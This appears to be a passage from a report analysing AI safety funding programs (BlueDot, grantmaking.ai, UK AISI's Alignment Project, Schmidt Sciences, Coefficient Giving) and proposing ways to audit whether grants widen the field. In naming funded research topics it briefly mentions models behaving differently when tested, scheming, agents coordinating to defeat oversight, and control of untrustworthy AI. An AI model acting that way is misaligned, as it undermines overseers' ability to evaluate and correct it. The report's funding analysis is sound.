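Anyone can apply, within some restrictions, and BlueDot says "Wildcards welcome." But it also says that its course participants, alumni and facilitators, and active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community, are more likely to get a grant. Favoring these groups is a reasonable shortcut for deciding in five days, because BlueDot has already seen some of these people work, but it also means that many grantees learned about AI safety from the same curriculum. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries, including China and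 India, which together have about a third of the world's population.

BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists three programs that its best small grantees could move on to, which offer $20,000 to $200,000 for career changes, media work, and new projects or organizations. Together they had made 114 grants worth $7.6 million, so even if every recipient had started with a Rapid Grant, only about 8 percent of Rapid Grants would have led to a larger one. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot asks what the money would change, such as whether the applicant could start sooner or take a more ambitious path. The same question would fit on a 15-minute form and would help show which small grants changed what recipients did.

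BlueDot publishes a list of grantees but doesn't seem to publish how many applicants it turns down. The most informative addition would be the completion reports, shared with permission and including those from failed projects. Reports from over a thousand small grants would be a useful record of what people have already tried.

### The grantmaking.ai round

*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the round on June 29, with priority review for anyone who applied by July 13 and decisions planned by July 28. Anton Makiievskyi provided the $1 million, and Manifund handled the payments. Applications were mostly public. Applicants didn't need a legal entity, but winners had to post brief public updates every quarter.

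The organizers reserved $100,000 for regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications. The remaining $900,000 could pay for 18 grants at the maximum size or 180 at the minimum. Rewarding comments is a promising way to find new judges, because a stranger can show good judgment in public before anyone trusts them with money. The three main reviewers were already part of Manifund's network, although one, Gavin Leech, said he was looking for critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas."

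Public comments, like Manifund's published reasons for grants, can also make judgments more alike. One commenter on Brooks's post suggested collecting reviewers' views privately before the discussion. The organizers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. In a round this short, a reviewer with many applications to read will probably rely on the comments already posted.

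Another commenter had a full-time job and did safety research as a volunteer. An extra $5,000 would change nothing for this person, but enough money to quit the job would. Someone replied that the commenter should ask for the smallest amount needed to quit, such as $30,000 for six months, and accept that the answer might be no. The person who replied also guessed that more money was available than great applicants. If so, faster decisions will widen the field less than a serious effort to find people who haven't thought of applying.

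The organizers don't seem to have published the round's results, including the number of applications, the winners and whether decisions came on time. Because the applications are mostly public, a later study could compare the winning and losing projects, which is impossible for most AI safety funders.

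## Open calls with a research agenda: the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences

Funders can reach researchers who haven't thought of applying by describing AI safety problems in terms those researchers already use. An economist who has never read an alignment paper may still recognize a question about incentives and hidden information. Publishing such questions in an open call gives researchers in other disciplines a reason to apply and some idea of what a useful answer would look like.

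The questions also limit the answers, because whoever writes them has already decided what the problem is and often what kind of solution seems plausible. This happened in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, where all the entrants worked from one report and most explored approaches ARC had already considered.

### How the Alignment Project works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the fund was worth over £15 million, or about $20 million. For comparison, Transformer counted about $12 million in technical alignment grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024. By February 2026, six more backers had joined and the fund had grown to over £27 million, or about $36 million.

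| Kind of backer | At launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research institutes | UK AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, investors and other funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AISTOF, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

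Academic and nonprofit teams could ask for £50,000 to £1 million, and companies could receive investment in exchange for equity. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. UK AISI's *How to apply* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe the six-step application procedure.

1. **Write the agenda.** AISI sorted its research questions by academic discipline and ordered them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.
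2. **Advertise.** Applicants had six weeks, until September 10. AISI held a webinar and published its answers to questions, so that nobody got private advice.
3. **Screen.** AISI's "research sponsors" judged short expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.
4. **Develop.** Each shortlisted applicant worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on the research plan and budget.
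5. **Review.** A panel without the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Each backer could also score proposals by its own criteria.
6. **Award.** AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

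| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | over 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | about 13% | about 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | about 7.5% |

If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

About 94 percent of the rejections came at the first screening, which AISI planned to finish in a week. Reading 800 applications for half an hour each would take 400 hours, or a full week for ten people. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias," because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed. This is a good safeguard, but it applied only to the last 101 decisions, after roughly 700 proposals had already failed.

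A funder could check its first screening by sending a random sample of 50 rejected applications to reviewers from the applicants' own disciplines. If those reviewers would have shortlisted five, about 70 of the 700 rejected applications probably deserved a closer look.

The rule that a successful application must pass all five criteria can also reduce variety. If a familiar proposal has a 90 percent chance of passing each criterion, and the five judgments are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of passing them all. An unusual proposal may be certain to pass on innovation but have only a 60 percent chance on relevance, 60 percent on actionability, 70 percent on feasibility and 80 percent on the team, which gives it a 20 percent chance overall. This is the opposite of a champion rule, since failing one criterion is enough to reject a project. AISI said that it judged expressions of interest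 "holistically," so reviewers may have been more forgiving at the first stage.

### What the terms meant for outsiders

The Alignment Project was open to researchers in any country and had no preference between theory and experiments or between large teams and individuals. But the lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organization for the whole grant period, which ruled out most PhD students. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organization to handle the money. Grants were paid monthly in arrears, which is manageable for a university but difficult for someone without savings.

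AISI told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. It also excluded training costs, because it expected teams to already have the necessary skills. That restriction seems odd for a program that wants people from other disciplines, since a mathematician may have every skill the project needs except knowledge of alignment.

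The sponsors partly make up for this by continuing to advise grantees after the award, typically in monthly calls, which gives newcomers someone to ask. Few of the other mechanisms offer this much help. But the advice depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and some of AISI's alignment staff have since left to help found Resolution.

Only shortlisted applicants received individual feedback, so about 700 people or teams had to guess why they were rejected. Even a one-line reason, such as "not relevant enough" or "relevant but too vague," would have helped outsiders decide whether to revise the idea or take it elsewhere.

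The five criteria also left out whether a project would happen without the funding. According to its grants page, UK AISI wants its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, to support research that would not otherwise take place. The same criterion would have been useful in the Alignment Project, since some of its winners are well-known professors with access to other money.

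### From 42 countries to eight

The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries but selected projects from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Even a narrowing this severe could have happened without any bias. If every country had sent the same number of applications, each would have sent about 19 and, at a 7.5 percent success rate, had a 77 percent chance of winning at least one grant. About 32 countries would then have won something. It is much more likely that a few countries sent most of the applications. If five countries did, and the other 37 sent one or two each, about four of those 37 would be expected to win. Assuming all five of the main applicant countries also won, the total would be about nine, which is close to the actual number.

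AISI could settle the question by publishing the number of applications and awards for each country. The same figures for each discipline would be even more useful, because they would show whether economists and psychologists had a lower success rate than computer scientists or just submitted fewer applications.

### Seven of the sixty projects

AISI published a full list of awardees, but its announcement describes only three projects in detail, chosen to illustrate the range. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes one, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) describes another.

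| Project | Leads' main field | Known earlier work on safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Machine learning | Yes |
| Models' awareness of being tested (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | Machine learning | Yes |
| More predictable training (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Physics | Yes, for Ganguli |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economics | None mentioned |
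| Designing Human-AI Interactions (Smolin and Dworczak) | Economics | None mentioned |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Statistics and operations research | None mentioned |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | Statistics and operations research | None mentioned |

With each project counted once, the effective number of fields is about 3.8. At least three of the seven projects have a lead who had already worked on safety. LawZero is Yoshua Bengio's organization for building AI that is safe by design. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda cites Abdelnabi's earlier work on models that behave differently when they are being evaluated. Ganguli received money from an Open Philanthropy alignment call in 2022, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him under interpretability.

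A researcher's discipline is a poor guide to whether a call has found someone new. The largest philanthropic funder, for example, had already paid for Ganguli's alignment research four years earlier. Some of the others may also have done relevant work that the announcements don't mention. Seven projects are too few to represent all 60, especially since AISI picked three of them for their variety and the other four come from institutions that publicize their grants. A researcher could extend the table in a few days using the full list and the leads' earlier publications.

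AISI's three examples rest on different premises. LawZero's system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, which works only if what the components write reflects what they compute.

Silverstein and Ganguli are studying optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimizer will reach. The solutions their optimizer reaches should follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether this still holds for larger models and whether it can be used to steer training toward safer results. Their work would still matter if models' written reasoning turned out to be misleading.

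Bergemann, Morris and colleagues are working on the rules and incentives around AI systems already in use. A developer can deliberately make a system forget something, which is not possible with a human employee, and they want to know when this would improve the system's behavior. The project depends on AI systems responding to incentives in ways that economic models can describe, but it does not require readable reasoning or predictable training.

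### Underrated areas and familiar ones

In the introduction to its post The Alignment Project, AISI said that it had "deliberately focused" on areas the AI safety community underrates. It also said that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects most. It asked readers not to take the amount of detail as a sign of importance, and planned to cover the other areas in as much detail in later versions.

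Both statements can be true, since people often work on a subject because they think others underrate it. But funders had not neglected scalable oversight. OpenAI listed it among its main interests for its 2023 Superalignment grants, and Schmidt Sciences included it in its 2026 call. Schmidt Sciences also said that most work on it so far had been theoretical and that the field now needed experiments, so the two funders may disagree about which part is underrated.

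The amount of detail in each part of the agenda probably affected who applied, whether or not AISI intended it to. An applicant whose discipline gets a precise question and a list of recent papers can write a proposal in a few days, while one whose discipline gets two general sentences has to work out a question first and then persuade a reviewer that it matters. A funder could reduce this difference by paying a researcher from each discipline to write its part of the agenda and delaying the call until the parts are about equally detailed.

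UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* encourages proposals on problems that the agenda doesn't mention, and suggests looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These lists are sensible places for a newcomer to start, but they come from three of the most familiar organizations in the field, all of which have links to the program. Anthropic is a backer, and the advisory board includes Redwood's chief executive and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

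*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, written by an outside reader, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and mentions information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples. Despite this breadth, the theoretical projects may share the premise that results about simplified models carry over to real AI systems. Two of the seven advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, describe the project on UK AISI's website as an attempt to get provable guarantees of alignment, and work of this kind usually proves something about a simplified model. If such results don't carry over, projects in complexity theory, learning theory and economic theory could all fail together.

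That would be a problem for a funder that held only the Alignment Project's grants, but it may be an advantage for the field as a whole. Most people who work on safety inside AI companies improve models by testing and adjusting their outputs, which doesn't require any theorem to hold. A portfolio of mathematical projects adds a premise that less of the field's work relies on. Funders should say whether they are trying to diversify their own grants or the whole field, because the same 60 projects can be a narrow set of grants and still make the field more diverse.

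### The second round that didn't open

In February 2026, AISI and the UK government both said that a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026. It gave no reason. AISI still expected to run other academic grant programs.

The delay matters most to the people this kind of call is meant to attract. An economist who wrote a first alignment proposal in 2025 and was narrowly rejected was told to revise it and try again, but a year later had nowhere obvious to send it. The sponsors of the 41 shortlisted proposals that failed had also spent several weeks on them. With the applicants' consent, AISI could have passed these proposals to its 15 partners, or funded some of the near misses by lottery whenever more money arrived.

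Winners face a similar problem later. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid for them directly. When the money runs out, established safety researchers can apply to several funders, but a newcomer's easiest option is to return to their old subject, where they have a reputation and know the funders. A funder should probably reserve some money for follow-on grants before it advertises to new disciplines, even if that means a smaller first round.

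### Schmidt Sciences' two calls

Schmidt Sciences announced its AI Safety Science program in February 2025, and by that summer it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. In 2026, it invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI program, which had a new agenda and much larger grants.

Its agenda has three aims.

- **Understand and forecast misalignment.** One question is when models exploit flaws in their training objectives, and how to tell this apart from ordinary error.
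- **Develop measurements and interventions that still work in new situations.** For example, researchers could study how to keep a safety test informative after developers have started optimizing for it.
- **Oversee superhuman systems and groups of AI systems.** This includes debate, and also asks when several agents learn to coordinate in ways that defeat oversight.

AISI sorted its research questions by discipline, while Schmidt Sciences sorted its own by problem. A machine learning researcher can probably use the Schmidt agenda more easily, because it cites recent papers and identifies what remains unknown. Schmidt Sciences also compares misalignment to problems in economics, law and control theory, and expects progress to require insights from other fields. But most of its questions use machine learning terms, such as "inductive biases" and "distribution shift," so a lawyer or economist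 would have to translate them before applying.

Schmidt Sciences calls its questions "not exhaustive" and accepts proposals that don't match any of them, as long as they clearly serve the scientific objective of a section. This gives applicants freedom over the method and the exact question, but less over the objective. Nearly all the objectives concern large trained models like today's and the agents built from them. An applicant who expects dangerous systems to work on different principles would have to argue against the agenda's starting point to qualify.

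Tier 1 of the call offers up to $1 million and Tier 2 offers $1 million to $5 million or more, both for one to three years. Schmidt Sciences expected to fund both tiers but was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 projects that could change what the field believes is possible.

With a fixed budget, larger grants fund fewer projects. A funder with $20 million, about what Manifund expected Schmidt Sciences to give to AI safety in 2026, could make 20 grants of $1 million or five of $4 million. If each smaller project has an independent 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. For five larger projects to match that, each needs an 18.5 percent chance, or 3.7 times the chance of a smaller one.

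Some research may easily meet that threshold. For example, testing an oversight method on a frontier model may be impossible with $1 million but straightforward with $4 million. Theoretical work usually doesn't improve nearly in proportion to its budget. Large grants also favor teams that can already manage them, so a funder that prefers Tier 2 could reserve a fixed share of the money for Tier 1 applicants it hasn't funded before.

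The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences are also not fully independent of each other. Schmidt Sciences is one of the Alignment Project's backers. Zico Kolter, who advises the Alignment Project, has a Schmidt grant, and Schmidt Sciences has supported research by Bengio, another adviser. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness would fit well in the Schmidt agenda, which includes almost the same question.

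### One call from five funders

Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, announced another call in 2026. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a pool of about $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Grants last one or two years and are capped at $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. The pool would pay for about ten projects at the higher cap or 33 at the lower one. Applications closed on August 8.

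A joint call saves applicants a great deal of work because one proposal reaches five funders, but it can also replace five decisions with one. If five funders decide independently and each has a 20 percent chance of funding an unusual project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With a single joint panel, the chance would be only 20 percent. Real funders agree more often than independent ones would, so the loss is smaller, and some of them might not have run a call on the subject by themselves.

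Partners can keep most of the savings and still judge projects separately if they share one application form and one eligibility check, then each fund the projects they like from their own contributions. The Alignment Project moved toward this by letting each backer score proposals by its own criteria. AISI's rules don't make clear whether a backer could use its score to rescue a project the panel disliked, or only to reject one the panel liked.

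### Why Coefficient Giving closed a call

Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call had a planned budget of about $40 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project's total funding. A year later, the organization closed one of its calls for reasons other than a lack of money.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), written by a team leader at Coefficient Giving, explains the decision. The organization responds to proposals, renews and expands earlier grants, and creates new projects by identifying a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it. Its staff wanted to create more projects because they hadn't received good applications to fill many important gaps. The missing work included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for verifying agreements about AI.

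Coefficient Giving closed the call to free up staff time for recruiting founders, which takes far more time per dollar than responding to proposals but which it expected to be more valuable. The post says that its staff would rather have had enough people to do both. It estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and that without the extra person, the money would usually be delayed by another year.

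Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the Alignment Project spent one hour on each of its 800 expressions of interest and 25 hours developing and reviewing each of the 101 full proposals. Awarding $36 million would then take about 3,300 hours, or two years of work for one person. That is $18 million per staff-year, which is lower than Coefficient Giving's estimate but not by an enormous factor. About three-quarters of the time would go to the shortlist, so excluding new applicants would save less time than it seems unless the funder also stopped helping applicants improve their proposals.

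Readers of the post questioned the shortage. A commenter who had worked as a temporary recommender for SFF named five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't choose good grants with part-time staff in a month or two if SFF could. The team leader gave four possible reasons why a good organization might still need money. It might want more of its funding from other donors, or its extra projects might fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. The other two reasons, the only ones that concern staff time, are that its needs might have grown since its last grant or that it might be waiting for a review.

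Another commenter estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, and said that 28 people per grantmaker didn't sound like an impossible workload. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the first number was probably too low, and that grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could work on safety if someone funded them. That is a fair answer for a funder trying to enlarge the field, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so the shortage of grantmakers is very hard to measure.

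A third commenter suggested hiring part-time outside reviewers, as most science funders do. This would particularly suit an open call meant to increase variety, because the reviewers would add hours and, if they came from other disciplines, different opinions. Full-time staff would still have to recruit them and resolve disagreements, but this would probably take less time than reading every application themselves.

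Recruiting founders can also widen the field in one respect. According to the post, much of the organization's success with this method came from finding people outside its immediate networks, who then built large new organizations to fill important gaps. But the staff choose the gap before looking for someone to fill it, whereas an applicant to an open call can point out a gap that nobody on the staff had noticed. A funder that stops accepting applications may never find out which of its assumptions were wrong, so even an open call with a tenth of the budget would be worth keeping.

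### Whether company money limits the research

AI companies have a stake in what safety research finds, and they may prefer work that makes their products more reliable to work that shows their methods can't be made safe. Four companies back the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough to fund about 12 projects at the average grant size.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money does not influence the existing selection process and only lets the program fund more already vetted projects. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after AISI had published the agenda and collected the applications, so it could not have shaped either.

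Under its rules, AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first screening onward and keeps its final panel separate from the sponsors, which adds some protection. These safeguards also matter for the advisers, since Bengio sits on the advisory board and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. The board guides the program's strategy and research focus, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the grant decision.

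The rules are looser than OpenAI's promise in two ways. Any backer may score applications by its own criteria, which would let a company favor projects it finds useful. Publication restrictions depend on the funding source and project type, and AISI told applicants to check before sharing results. It mentioned that projects with venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. A researcher who expects to criticize a backer should ask before signing which backer is paying and whether that backer can delay publication.

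The known awards give little support to the strongest version of the worry about company influence. LawZero is developing an alternative to the kind of agents the backers sell, and Bergemann, Morris and colleagues want to give policymakers tools for governing AI. But the agenda covers how to control AI systems or make them safe, and a company can be comfortable with almost any findings on that subject. A study of whether companies should stop building more capable systems would probably have failed on relevance, even if governments had supplied all the money. If company influence narrows the research, it is more likely to do so through the scope of a call than through the choice of applicants.

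The AI Safety Fund is closer to industry because AI developers manage it through the Frontier Model Forum. It awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grant went to Apollo Research for tools that detect scheming from a model's visible behavior, and another went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting certain biological threats.

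These topics are narrower and more practical than the Alignment Project's. They deal with harms that companies already have to manage, and Apollo had support from several other funders. But governments and foundations also worry about biological threats and cyberattacks, so the topics alone don't prove that companies directed the money toward their own needs. The fund also has far less to spend, which is a reason to choose a few specific subjects.

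Companies contribute amounts that are small for them but make up a large part of a program's budget. DIGIT called the Alignment Project's £27 million a "rounding error" beside spending on AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than a thousandth of a percent of that valuation, but about a fifth of the program's budget. Relying on such a contribution could make a program's staff careful about offending the company, even if the company never asks for anything.

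A program can reduce that pressure by collecting several years of funding from companies in advance, on terms that don't let them withdraw it. It can also publish which backer paid for each project, how the panel ranked the projects, and any case where a backer's score changed the result. Outsiders could then compare the projects companies supported with those governments and foundations supported from the same pool of applications.

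## How to judge whether the portfolio became wider

Judging whether a mechanism widened a portfolio requires comparing its grants with what the funder, or the field, was paying for before. A list of winners is not enough because it covers only one round, even if it names who paid for each grant. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a comparison, but an outsider could make a rough one from public grant lists.

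### Six steps

1. Fix a baseline year. This should be the last full year before the mechanism started, and the auditor should choose it before looking at any results. Someone who is free to compare 2026 with whichever earlier year looks narrowest will always find progress.
2. Code each grant by topic and by shared premise. For the premise, the coder completes the sentence "This work would be of little use if it turned out that..." Two people should do this separately, without knowing which program made the grant, and publish how often they agreed.
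3. Trace the original money past any intermediary to the person, company or government that supplied it. If AISTOF makes a grant through Manifund, the money comes from AISTOF's donors.
4. List who decided, and separate the people who could approve or block the grant from those who only gave advice.
5. Check whether the grantee already had funding for the same line of work, from this funder or another. A program that pays for unusual work someone else already supports widens its own portfolio but adds little to the field's.
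6. Return after two years to see whether anyone is still doing the work, who pays for it, and whether its topic or premise has changed.

If the funder publishes its applications, the auditor should code the rejected ones too. At the British Academy, awards became more diverse mostly because the applicants did, and an auditor who looked only at the awards would have attributed the change to the lottery.

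### Four large grants, coded

Coefficient Giving's post about its 2026 expansion lists four grants and their amounts, which can serve as a small practice sample. The sample isn't representative, because Coefficient Giving picked these grants to illustrate its ambitions. The coding rule has four parts.

- Count the whole announced commitment, including conditional money, and don't divide it by the number of years.
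- Give each grant one topic, based on how the funder or grantee describes the work.
- Record only the premise that most of the work needs.
- Count a grantee as an existing one if Coefficient Giving describes it that way.

| Grant | Amount | Topic | Main premise | Named recommenders | Earlier funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Alignment theory and related experiments | Mathematical theory can tell us something useful about real AI systems | None | New organization, but part of the team had other funders |
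| Redwood Research | over $70M | Control of untrustworthy AI | Developers can safely get useful work from AI systems that may be working against them | Jake Mendel, Matt MacDermott | Existing grantee |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Data and benchmarks on AI progress | Better public information leads to better decisions | Catherine Brewer, Luke Muehlhauser | Existing grantee |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10M | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety | Mathematical theory can tell us something useful about real AI systems | None | New organization |

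The four grants total about $308 million, and the effective number of grants is 2.7. The effective number of premises is slightly lower, at 2.5, because Resolution and Tsimerman's institute depend on the same premise. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are the main original source of the money for all four grants. Two new organizations received 55 percent of the total, and the post doesn't name who recommended their grants, so an outsider can't complete step 4 for that share.

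The effective number of topics depends heavily on how the auditor assigns topics to organizations. Only Resolution and Redwood mainly do safety research, and if each is assigned one topic, the effective number is 1.7. But Resolution lists five areas it is excited about, and splitting its money evenly among them raises the figure to 5.3. That is probably too high for now, since Resolution plans to start with only some of these areas. An auditor should publish both figures, along with the number of organizations whose failure would end the work.

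Counting each grant's total without dividing it by the number of years it covers can also make one year look unusually concentrated when the sample mixes long and short grants. Redwood's grant covers two years at about $35 million a year, while Epoch's covers three at about $23 million a year.

These four grants can't show any change without a baseline. 2024 would be a sensible baseline for Coefficient Giving because its AI safety spending more than doubled in 2025.

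### What maps of the field show

A baseline for the whole field is harder to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the predecessor of Arb Research's 2025 catalogue, was partly meant to show funders what others had already funded and how much they had given, but it says this "proves to be hard." The 2025 edition doesn't collate funding figures. It does estimate how many full-time people work on most research agendas, and for many it also gives a "target case," meaning how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant to address.

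The table combines estimates from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* with some target cases that only Arb Research's Alignment Forum copy gives.

| Line of work | Full-time people | Target case | Listed funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | None given | Most of the industry |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | Worst case | None listed |
| Capability evaluations | over 100 | Average | Companies, governments, foundations |
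| Safeguards around deployed models | over 100 | Average | Most of the big laboratories |
| Control | 5–50 | Worst case | None listed |
| Developmental interpretability | 10–50 | Worst case | Manifund, SFF, EA Funds |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works given enough resources) | 5–10 | None given | UK AISI |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's approach) | 1–10 | Worst case | None listed |
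| Scientist AI | 1–10 | Pessimistic | ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and others |
| Brainlike-AGI safety (copying the brain circuits behind social instincts) | 1–5 | Worst case | Astera Institute |

Iterative alignment, the area with the most researchers, rests on about ten assumptions by Arb's count, including that it will be hard for models to deceive people at the first attempt and that models learn roughly human concepts. Several areas that prepare for worse cases have fewer than ten researchers each. The big exception is reverse engineering, which prepares for worse cases but has many researchers, so not everyone in a crowded area is an optimist.

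The catalogue also codes agendas by the problem they could help solve, which saves an auditor some of the work in step 2. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction. These counts don't measure how many people or how much money each problem gets. Two agendas can work on the same problem from opposite premises, so the auditor still has to code the premises separately.

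It is hard to say how the field has changed. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimated that 13 people worked on capability evaluations at ARC and about 50 elsewhere. The 2025 catalogue puts more than 100 people on capability evaluations and has separate entries for testing autonomy (10–50 people), situational awareness (30–70) and scheming (30–60), some of which the 2023 entry covered. Evaluation has clearly grown, but these figures don't show by how much, because the categories changed and the same person can appear in more than one.

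The same problem affects every comparison between editions. *Methodology*, the page on how Arb made the 2025 catalogue, calls its categories specific to that year. The main division used to be between controlling models and understanding them, and is now between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. An auditor should therefore recode the older list of projects with the new categories. The number of links also rose, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb thinks the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would account for a 44 percent increase over two years, not 300 percent. Most of the rest probably comes from a more thorough search.

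The maps are also too coarse to show the effects of small grants. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put "1–10" people on the agenda of Alex Altair, who runs an agent foundations group. Altair commented on the review that the agenda had averaged 2 people that year. If a seed grant let him hire four more, his group would triple in size but its entry would stay the same.

Individual entries can also be wrong. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, reported that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gave nonexistent titles for the company's papers and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry. The review is good enough to show that iterative alignment employs far more people than heuristic explanations, but a funder should contact the researchers before deciding that a line of work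 is neglected.

### Money and reviewers that programs share

Steps 3 and 4 of the audit show many overlaps in people and funding among the programs that could add variety. The three main reviewers for grantmaking.ai are also Manifund regrantors. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF back the Alignment Project, and Lightcone Commons draws on the same large donors as SFF.

Programs that share a donor can all lose funding at once, as the Future Fund's regrantors did, but they may still choose different projects. For example, SFF's speculators have backed projects that SFF's panel valued much less.

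The Alignment Project's link to its backers is even weaker evidence of who made the choices. AISI's sponsors made most of the rejections at the first screening, and Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF could score proposals only within a process that AISI ran.

Shared reviewers are more of a problem for variety, because people bring the same assumptions to each program. But they may see different projects in each. For example, a Manifund regrantor often funds acquaintances, while the same person reviewing for grantmaking.ai would read public applications from strangers.

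Reviewers with no formal links aren't necessarily independent either. Two reviewers who have never met may have learned the subject from the same course and read the same forum for ten years.

A funder can test directly whether reviewers are independent by having them judge the same applications. Suppose two linked reviewers each pick 20 projects out of 100. If they chose at random, they would agree on 4 on average. If they agree on 12, they have something in common, but it could be the ability to recognize good work. The funder can then ask a reviewer from outside the network to pick 20 from the same pool. If the outsider agrees with each of them on about 11, the two linked reviewers probably see quality that anyone would see. If the outsider agrees with each of them on only 5, the two linked reviewers more likely share a taste or a premise.

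Most of grantmaking.ai's applications are already public, so this would take little more than a few outsiders' time. It would also identify projects that only the outsiders liked, which might be worth funding.

### Where seeded variety gets lost

A program can seed many unusual projects without widening the field if next-stage funders prefer familiar ones. Suppose a program makes 100 seed grants of $10,000, half of them to unusual projects. A larger funder then gives $500,000 each to 30 percent of the familiar projects and 10 percent of the unusual ones.

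| Stage | Familiar projects | Unusual projects | Unusual share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed grants | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round of follow-on funding | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| After a second round with the same odds | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

The first round of follow-on funding is ten times as large as all the seed grants combined, so after that round unusual projects have received only 27 percent of the total money. An auditor who looked only at the seed grants would conclude that the portfolio was very wide.

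There is little public data on how often seed-funded projects later raise more money. A program could provide it by categorizing its seed grants when it makes them and publishing which projects raised more, from whom, and after how many rejections.

Comparing follow-on funding for familiar and unusual projects would require many grants. If later funders had no preference between the two, a gap at least as large as 6 of 20 familiar projects funded against 2 of 20 unusual ones, in either direction, would appear about one time in four. Several programs could pool their records to get a clearer answer.

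Projects can also become less unusual as they grow. Neuronpedia, for example, ended up serving interpretability, one of the more crowded areas in the field. The project succeeded, but it added less variety than one might have expected from the first grant. The two-year visit in step 6 should therefore include coding the project's topic and premise again.

Programs that aim for variety could reserve some follow-on money for projects that larger funders have turned down. Even a smaller grant than a large funder would give could pay for another year of work, which may produce results that persuade another funder.

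### Resolution

Resolution, first called Sequent, is the largest example of a line of work that received seed funding and later attracted more. It brings together researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team, under Geoffrey Irving.

Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant includes a small budget for regranting to outside alignment research and shared infrastructure for the field.

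This is much more money than the diversifying programs have had.

| Program | Total | Awards | Resolution's grant as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
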